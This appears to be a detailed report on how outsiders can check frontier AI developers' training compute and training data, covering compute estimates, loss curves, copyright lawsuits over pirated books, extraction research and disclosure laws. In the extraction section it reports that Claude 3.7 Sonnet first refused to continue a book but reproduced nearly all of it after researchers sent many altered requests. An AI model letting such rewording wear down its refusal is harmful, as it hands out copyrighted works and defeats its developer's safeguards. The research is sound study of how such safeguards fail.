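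The accounts don't give costs for individual models, so Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from what the companies had published about their models, and used the disclosures only for the total. A run can also start in one year and end in the next, which can split its cost between accounting periods. A company that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while one that buys them spreads the price over several years, so two identical runs can appear as different expenses.

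Anthropic's finances show that a company's total spending reveals little about the cost of a single model. Epoch AI put the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, using figures reported by The Information. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that $6.8 billion of this was spent on computing. These numbers came from press reports and company projections, not audited accounts. In November 2026, the month Anthropic went public, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

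Such totals can at least put an upper limit on training compute. At $2 per H100 hour and 40% utilisation, $433 million buys about 3×10^26 FLOP, so no model that Anthropic trained entirely in 2023 could have used more. But that limit is 30 times the European threshold, so it isn't low enough to tell whether any model exceeded the threshold.

DeepSeek may soon have to publish its own accounts. 字母榜 reported in September 2026 that the company had raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, hired its first chief financial officer and begun preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. Chinese listing documents normally cover three full years, so one filed in 2027 would reach back to 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3. The accounts might still omit the cost of the chips used to train V3, because High-Flyer may have bought them.

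## Claude's training compute and the December 2026 disclosure

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to recalculate its training cost, but outsiders could only guess at the training compute of Anthropic's Claude models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, posted the same limit on X that day. Both had worked on the 2020 paper that explained the factor of 6 in the formula for training compute.

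At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. This amount of compute is only 2.6 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Kaplan's explanation is that recent progress has come more from better training methods than from larger runs.

### Which models the statement covers

McCandlish clarified that the limit includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Without that clarification, the figure would be much less informative about reasoning models.

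McCandlish's wording was "most of the Claude models we released this year". That counts models regardless of size, and Anthropic releases small models, such as Haiku 5.5, as well as large ones. If it released 15 models in 2026, seven of them could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with higher compute for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov thinks the models below the limit probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. (Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so strictly the statement doesn't apply to it.)

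The statement also does not cover Anthropic's unreleased models. Kaplan's post includes data on three of them, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is the most capable one Anthropic uses internally.

A model's reported training compute also depends on what counts as training it. Nesov suspects that Anthropic continues pretraining from earlier saved versions of its models, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the model underlying Mythos 5. If Anthropic counted only the extra training for such a model, or left out the teacher model's compute, its figure would be lower than one calculated under Casper and colleagues' accounting principles.

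### Why benchmark scores give estimates that are too high

Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, or chip-hours by chip speed. When a developer discloses none of these figures, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores instead. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

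To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3 70B, the method gave 2.0×10^25 FLOP instead of 6.3×10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

These errors go in both directions, but progress in training methods pushes the estimates for new models upwards. If a developer finds a way to get the same scores from a third of the compute, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the new model's compute threefold. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later Google model, because it expected the estimate to be too high.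 It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which may score higher by using more compute on each answer.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, almost entirely by comparing it with other models. It reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and estimated 1.5×10^26 FLOP, with a probable range from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 5×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI labels both estimates "speculative", which under its methods guide means that the true value could be 31 times higher or lower.

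A developer's remarks about cost can narrow the range of compute estimates. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The top of Epoch AI's range is still about nine times the bottom, and the estimate also depends on Anthropic's word.

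### Inferring size from price and speed

An API's price gives outsiders another way in. Processing one input token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an outsider who knows how much chip time a token uses can calculate the number of active parameters. The outsider subtracts an assumed profit margin from the price, converts what is left into chip time, and then into operations:

active parameters ≈ (cost per token × operations per dollar) / 2.

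Suppose a company charges $5 per million input tokens and has a gross margin of 75%. With the remaining $1.25, it can rent an H100 for 37.5 minutes at $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chip performs about 8.9×10^17 operations in that time, or 890 billion per token. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this one has around 445 billion active parameters.

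Each assumption greatly affects the estimate. At 65% utilisation, the same price implies 723 billion active parameters. A 50% margin implies 890 billion, as does switching to 8-bit arithmetic at the original margin. All three changes together give 2.9 trillion. Companies rarely publish the margin on a single model, and they can charge more for a better model even if it costs no more to run.

Output speed is a partial check on a model's size. To write each token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory, and an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If eight H100s each achieve 40% of that speed and the model writes 48 tokens a second, it has about 223 billion active parameters at one byte each. With 16 chips, the same output speed implies about 450 billion, and outsiders don't know how many chips the company uses. Many providers also use a small model to draft several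 tokens for the large one to check, which makes the output faster without changing the large model's size.

### Nesov's estimate for Opus 4

Nesov had used this kind of reasoning about costs and margins to estimate the Opus 4 series, and revised the estimate after the disclosure. To estimate pretraining compute, Nesov also needed the number of training tokens. Nesov assumed a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, with the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters, which is the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute.

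| | Original | Revised | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% | |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion | 1.4-fold |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 | 2-fold |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion | 2.9-fold |
| Pretraining compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 3.0×10^26 | 7.3×10^25 | 4.2-fold |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit | |
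| Equivalent number of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2-fold |

Lower utilisation makes each token more expensive to process, so the same price and margin imply a smaller model. Nesov sets the number of training tokens as a multiple of the number of parameters, so training compute scales with the square of the parameter count. A 1.44-fold cut in parameters lowers compute 2.1-fold, and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters accounts for the rest of the reduction.

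Nesov needed both changes to get the estimate below Anthropic's limit. The estimate is 1.5×10^26 with either 450 billion parameters and the old ratio or 650 billion parameters and the new ratio.

The hardware figures are consistent with the same fourfold drop. At 40% utilisation, the run would last just under three months in both versions. The revised run uses half as many chips, and each chip does half as many operations per second because 16-bit arithmetic is slower. A figure such as "10^26 FLOP" is therefore hard to interpret without the number format, and Epoch AI's database does not adjust for it.

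Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the revised estimate isn't evidence that the statement is true. It shows only that a plausible model could fall narrowly within the limit. The formula covers only pretraining, whereas Anthropic's limit includes later training. If later training took half as much compute as pretraining, the total would be 1.1×10^26. The limit also leaves little room for overtraining, or training past the compute-optimal point to get a better model of the same size. With 450 billion active parameters, pretraining alone reaches 10^26 at 82 tokens per parameter. Nesov thinks Anthropic probably does overtrain some models.

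Epoch AI's figure for the original Opus 4, 1.5×10^26 FLOP, lies between Nesov's two estimates, of which only the revised one falls within Epoch AI's probable range. Anthropic's statement doesn't refute Epoch AI's figure, because Opus 4 is a 2025 model. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Opus 4 but no later Claude models for comparison.

### The loss curves

Kaplan's post was mainly about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. If it always gave that token a probability of one half, its loss would be 1 bit per token. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards.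 Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, lists many of the values. It also gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
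| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o's loss is more than three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two have similar AECI scores. Outsiders cannot tell from this gap which model was better pretrained. Kaplan cautioned that each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

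The choice of data matters because some text is easier to predict. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a company that develops coding models, gives losses for open models on three sets of unpublished or held-out text. DeepSeek V4 Pro had losses of 0.202 on private code, 0.404 on research papers and 0.678 on mathematical reasoning. The ranking of models also depends on the text, as DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowly beat NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on code but clearly lost to it on mathematics. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, which outsiders can't obtain.

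Units matter because companies split text into tokens differently. If two equally good models both average 0.5 bits per character, the one with Llama 3's tokenizer scores 1.97 bits per token and the one with Llama 2's scores 1.59. Magic avoids this problem by measuring bits per byte. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its curve for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, even the curve's shape is unreliable at that point.

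The shape of a loss curve can at least suggest that something changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026.

Neither curve shows how much compute went into training the models, because a better method can lower loss as much as a larger run. Magic reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later training. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, which suggests they share a pretrained model, yet 3.7 scores ten points higher on AECI. A verifier could use matching losses to work out which models share a base, but not to check a limit on total training compute.

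### Who could confirm the figure

Anthropic's 10^26 limit is a vague self-report, and Anthropic's motives are mixed. A low figure supports Kaplan's argument that training compute is a poor measure of capability, and it makes the company look efficient two weeks after it sold shares to the public. But 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the compute threshold in US rules for large developers to 10^25, which would make it harder for developers with modest training runs to escape those rules.

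To confirm the limit for one model, a verifier would want its active parameter count, the number of tokens at each training stage, and the chip-hours, chip type and number format. Bills from the cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic could be used to check the chip-hours independently, but only if someone could match them to particular runs. Company totals are far too large to help, since Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, nearly $10 billion by Epoch AI's count, would pay for about 70 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each. Ruling out a larger run would require a record of what all the company's chips did.

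METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has seen more of the relevant data than most outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, and interviewed employees about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's access included figures on pretraining, later training and the training compute in each area, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

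METR was studying the speed of research, not checking compute figures. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. AECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic described AI's speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the indicators from the private data. The public wording was defensible, but it made the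 result sound further from two than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers can therefore learn that the public evidence is incomplete, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

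The same arrangement could work for training compute: an evaluator with the right records could state whether a named model stayed below 10^26 FLOP without revealing its size, its token count or anything else a rival could use. The evaluator would need original job logs and bills, because Anthropic's own summary would only repeat the self-report. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. With the logs for one Claude model, such an evaluator could calculate its training compute, as anyone can for Llama 3.1 405B, but without relying on the developer's published chip-hours.

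## Books in the training data of Llama and Claude

An evaluator with Anthropic's job logs could calculate a Claude model's training compute without learning which books the model was trained on. Most of what outsiders know about the books used to train Llama and Claude comes from two copyright lawsuits that authors filed in federal court in Northern California, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Court records show that both companies took millions of files from pirate libraries.

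### What the companies had published

Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models*, listed each source and its share of the training mix. Books made up 4.5%, or about 63 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens. They came from Project Gutenberg, which offers books out of copyright, and from Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks. Authors sued Meta less than five months after the paper appeared. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta said only that the data came from "publicly available sources", and it still used that phrase for Llama 3.1.

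Anthropic's descriptions also became vaguer. In December 2021, its researchers reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that "internet books" made up 32% of the natural-language text used to train their experimental models. The March 2024 model card for Claude 3 describes a mix of public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, and data from contractors and Anthropic itself, without mentioning books.

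None of these statements was clearly false. Anyone can download a pirated book, so in a loose sense it is "publicly available".

### What the court records added

The two main sources are June 2025 rulings from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California: Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in the Anthropic case, and Judge Vince Chhabria's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Both describe downloads from shadow libraries, websites that offer books for free regardless of copyright. The largest include Library Genesis (LibGen) and Anna's Archive, which combines several others.

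| | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Part of the data for Llama 1 and 2 | 196,640 books, early 2021 |
| LibGen | First download in October 2022 | At least 5 million copies, June 2021 |
| Other shadow libraries | Anna's Archive, early 2024 | Pirate Library Mirror, at least 2 million copies, July 2022 |
| Paid sources | Licensing talks, later abandoned | Millions of print books, bought and scanned from 2024 |
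| Plaintiffs' own books | At least 666 copies, 13 authors | At least two titles from each of three authors |

Meta first downloaded LibGen to see whether books of that kind were worth licensing, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses. But publishers often didn't hold the rights to license books for AI training, and only one named a price. In spring 2023, after the question reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It gave up on licensing once it confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books publishers were offering.

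Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from pirating books to buying them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. The company later became less keen on training with pirated copies for legal reasons, though it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. His team bought print books in bulk, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

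Anthropic's total of over seven million is the number of copies, not titles. The company had five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. The later settlement covers only about 482,000 books because it counts each title once and excludes books without a standard book number or a timely US copyright registration.

### Downloading, storing and training

A company may store a book without training a model on it. Anthropic's engineers copied selected parts of the company's library into each training mix, removed duplicates and page headers, and converted the rest into tokens. According to Judge Alsup's order, they didn't use every pirated book for training, but they did use at least two portions of LibGen and several portions of the Pirate Library Mirror. The public order doesn't link any title to a named version of Claude.

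A spreadsheet that Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers might have done so. It showed what went into various training mixes, but Anthropic took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled, and he held the resulting gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. The spreadsheet would be more useful to a verifier than the count of downloads.

The legal outcome also depends on which act the court is judging.

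| Act | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Bartz v. Anthropic* |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the books | Fair use, given the evidence presented | Fair use |
| Downloading from shadow libraries | Fair use, as a step towards training | Not fair use when the aim was a permanent library |
| Scanning purchased books | Did not arise | Fair use |
| Uploading pirated books to others | Undecided | Not among the claims |

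In American law, fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. The two judges disagreed about how it applies to copies that a company downloads but never trains on. Chhabria reasoned that testing whether a collection makes good training data is a sensible first step, so those downloads had the same purpose as training (passage reproduced in *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Alsup treated keeping a library "forever" as a separate use that Anthropic should have paid for.

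Chhabria's ruling for Meta binds only the thirteen authors who sued. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta won because the authors presented no meaningful evidence of that harm.

### Where the cases stand in late 2026

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement, or about $3,000 per book. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026 and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. The settlement compensates owners for the pirated copies, and it spared Anthropic a trial at which the contents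 of its training mixes might have become public.

The Meta case continues. Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025) reports that Chhabria dismissed a claim about removed copyright notices two days after the main ruling. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the authors asked him for permission to appeal the fair use decision. Their claim that Meta distributed their books while torrenting is still before him. In torrenting, users download pieces of a file from each other and usually upload pieces in return. Meta argues that any uploading was an unavoidable part of a fair use. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but it apparently didn't stop them during the download.

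On 28 October 2026, Chhabria took over three more suits by authors against Meta, according to *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026), a report from the case-tracking site PayAuthors.

### Why lawsuits uncovered it

In US civil lawsuits, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company has to hand over internal messages and files, answer written questions, and supply a witness who testifies under oath on its behalf. False testimony is a crime and judges can punish a company that withholds evidence, whereas voluntary disclosure carries no comparable risk.

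Plaintiffs can also get access to the data itself. Most Books3 filenames identify the book inside, and the other two collections that Anthropic downloaded came with catalogues of titles and authors. The plaintiffs' expert could therefore count copies of particular works, which no test of the finished model could have done. There was a single copy of Kirk Wallace Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, for example.

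In the Meta case, this evidence came out slowly. PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) reports that torrenting had been mentioned early on, but in a way that indicated Meta was not doing it. Chhabria let the authors add the claim in January 2025. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that Meta admitted in early 2025 to holding back relevant documents until the discovery deadline had passed. Chhabria gave the authors extra discovery to make up for it, and in September 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to produce the log of every command typed on the servers it used for torrenting.

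In August 2026, Meta's witness on torrenting, James Beldock, testified under oath that the company had no record of who had approved the use of LibGen. He also said that one engineer had directly downloaded about 7 million LibGen files in 2023, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026). In October, Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved the downloads and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted around 13 July 2023, six days after the authors sued (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). The timing looks bad, but the order makes no finding about why Meta deleted the data.

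A company's own list of its training data can also be incomplete. In another copyright suit, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

All this takes years and a great deal of money. Four years after Meta first downloaded LibGen, the court was still trying to establish who had approved it, and the docket had reached 880 entries. The Anthropic case produced a ruling ten months after the complaint, but that was still four years after Anthropic downloaded LibGen. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the court set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. Anthropic had to pay its own lawyers too. A regulator couldn't investigate every new model this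 way. The lawsuits may also have made developers less candid, since Meta was sued soon after its most detailed disclosure.

### Membership inference

Without access to the files, an outsider can only test the model. Membership inference starts from the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on. The tester runs a passage through the model and calculates its average loss, the same measure that Kaplan and Pachocki published for whole companies' models:

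score = average of −log₂(probability the model gave to each actual token).

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the passage's score is the average, 2. The tester picks a threshold, say 2.5, and classifies any passage that scores below it as training data. Some more elaborate versions use only the least predictable tokens. Others subtract the score that another model gives the same passage, since some text is easy for any model to predict.

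Researchers summarise how well such a test works with a number called AUC. It is the chance that the test rates a random passage from the training data as more likely to be in that data than a random passage from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five of these tests on the Pythia models. They knew the right answers because Pythia's training data is public. For most kinds of text, the tests barely beat guessing. One reason is that a large model trains on most of its data only about once, so each text affects it only slightly. Another is that new text overlaps heavily with old text, through quotations and stock phrases. Some earlier tests had looked much better because they compared articles from before a model's cutoff date with articles from after it, so they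 could succeed by detecting an article's age.

Zhang, Das and colleagues raised a more basic objection the same year in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A test result is evidence only if we know the false-positive rate, meaning how often the test would give a positive result for a model that had never trained on the text. At a rate of 1%, testing 482,000 unused books would produce about 4,800 false positives. Measuring the rate for a particular novel would require retraining the same model without it. Testing other novels that the developer certainly didn't use is no substitute, because those are usually newer, and the test may be reacting to the difference in age.

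The objection doesn't apply if the author plans ahead. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one of them with a book and keeps the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on the book, each string, including the published one, has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest loss. The false-positive rate is therefore known without retraining the model.

*STAMP Your Content*, a 2025 paper by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, applies this idea to ordinary prose. The owner writes several reworded versions of a text, publishes one, and later checks whether the model predicts the published version better than the private ones. Averaging over many passages makes a small difference detectable. The method detected test collections that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. It cannot help Kadrey or Bartz, because their books were published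 long ago in a single version.

The best general-purpose tests are still weak. Also in 2025, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many models of up to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, leaving out different texts each time to learn how each text changes the score. Even with this retraining, which outsiders normally can't do, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Retraining Llama 3.1 70B once would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, and the method needs many copies. All these tests also need log probabilities, which leading models such as GPT-6 Astra don't return.

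### Verbatim extraction

Outsiders have much stronger evidence that a book was in the training data when a model can reproduce a long passage from it word for word. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this for open models in their 2025 paper, *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They did this by multiplying the probabilities of those 50 tokens, so they didn't have to generate any text.

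Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing each of the 50-token passages that cover 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A 50% chance requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. The first Llama model, at 65 billion parameters, had at least a 50% chance for passages covering only 4.4% of the book.

Coincidence can't explain such a result. If a model averages 2.5 bits per token on unfamiliar prose, the chance that it produces a given 50-token passage is 2^−125, or about 1 in 4×10^37. The text must have been in the training data in some form, though not necessarily in a pirated copy of the book, because fans quote *Harry Potter* all over the web. Extraction also doesn't show whether the developer used a pirated file or scanned a book it had bought, and under Alsup's ruling that difference decides whether the copy was lawful.

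Closed models can also reproduce books. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (January 2026), tested whether four commercial models would continue the opening of a book and then keep going. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but after the researchers tried many slightly altered versions of the request, it produced 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly verbatim. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. Alsup had relied on the plaintiffs not alleging that Claude gave users copies of their books, and he noted that they could bring a different case if it did.

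The results vary widely from book to book. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Yet according to Judge Chhabria's order, all the plaintiffs' books were in the collections that Meta downloaded, and Meta added the downloaded books to Llama's training data. Someone who judged by extraction alone would probably have concluded that Meta had not used the novel.

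Outsiders can sometimes prove that a developer used a text, but they can't prove from the model that it didn't. A model that trained on a book once may retain almost nothing detectable. Developers can also train a model not to recite, as Meta did. Its expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books, and the plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests from the model that recited the most. Famous books are the easiest to detect because models best retain what appears often in their training data, which is also why recall of obscure facts is a clue to a model's size. To prove that it didn't use a book, a developer has to open its records, for instance by showing that the training run used only a dataset it had committed to beforehand.

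### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets, describe licensed and user data in general terms, and list the most heavily scraped web domains. Large companies have to list the top 10% of domains by volume of text, but they don't have to list individual works.

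Under this template, an honest summary for a model trained on LibGen would probably have to name LibGen, which Meta's phrase "publicly available sources" did not do. A company could cover books it bought and scanned in one general sentence. The template is even less useful for checking training compute, because developers state the amount of text only in broad ranges. One range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models of the same size in that range could differ 10,000-fold in training compute. Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens would fall under "more than 10 trillion".

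Developers can disclose more than the EU summary requires. The Swiss team behind the open model Apertus published its summary and also released what others need to rebuild the training data, so readers can compare the two. Readers have nothing public to compare a closed model's summary to. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a company has filled in the form properly, but the AI Act's preamble tells it not to go through the training data work by work, so it isn't expected to check whether a particular book, such as *Sandman Slim*, was in the data.

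California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that gives the sources or owners, the approximate number of items and the collection period. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. A company that trained on pirated books could meet the copyright requirement by answering "yes". OpenAI and Anthropic have posted statements that describe broad types of source, such as public web pages, licensed data and users' conversations, but name no books.

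Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over the law in December 2025. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak and taking its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. The trade secrets claim is hard to reconcile with the law's limited requirements, since a company can comply without revealing the proportions of its data mix.

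AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to check the statements. California could still sue a company over a false statement under its general law against unfair business practices. To prove the statement false, it would have to get the training files through discovery, as the authors did.

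## European Union rules on reporting training compute

The European Union, unlike California, has a regulator that can demand figures for training compute and fine a company for false answers. Under the AI Act, a developer must tell the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, but it still relies mostly on developers' own figures.

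### What developers have to report

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

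Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large runs in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for them to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring the total throughout development.

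The notification must include an estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended asking for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one based on the parameters. The Commission instead lets developers choose their method, so a notification may not include a second estimate for the regulator to compare with the first.

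Article 53 and Annex XI require developers to keep technical documentation, available on request, that covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the training compute, the training time and the energy used. The number of parameters and amount of data are enough to estimate training compute with the parameter formula. The hardware formula also needs the number and type of chips, which the Annex doesn't explicitly list.

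Developers of open models are exempt from this documentation under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open developer that understates its compute could therefore also avoid having to keep the records that would reveal this. Outsiders could still count the model's parameters but not the tokens it was trained on.

### Which operations count

The guidelines count the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

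| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training | yes |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the new one starts from | yes |
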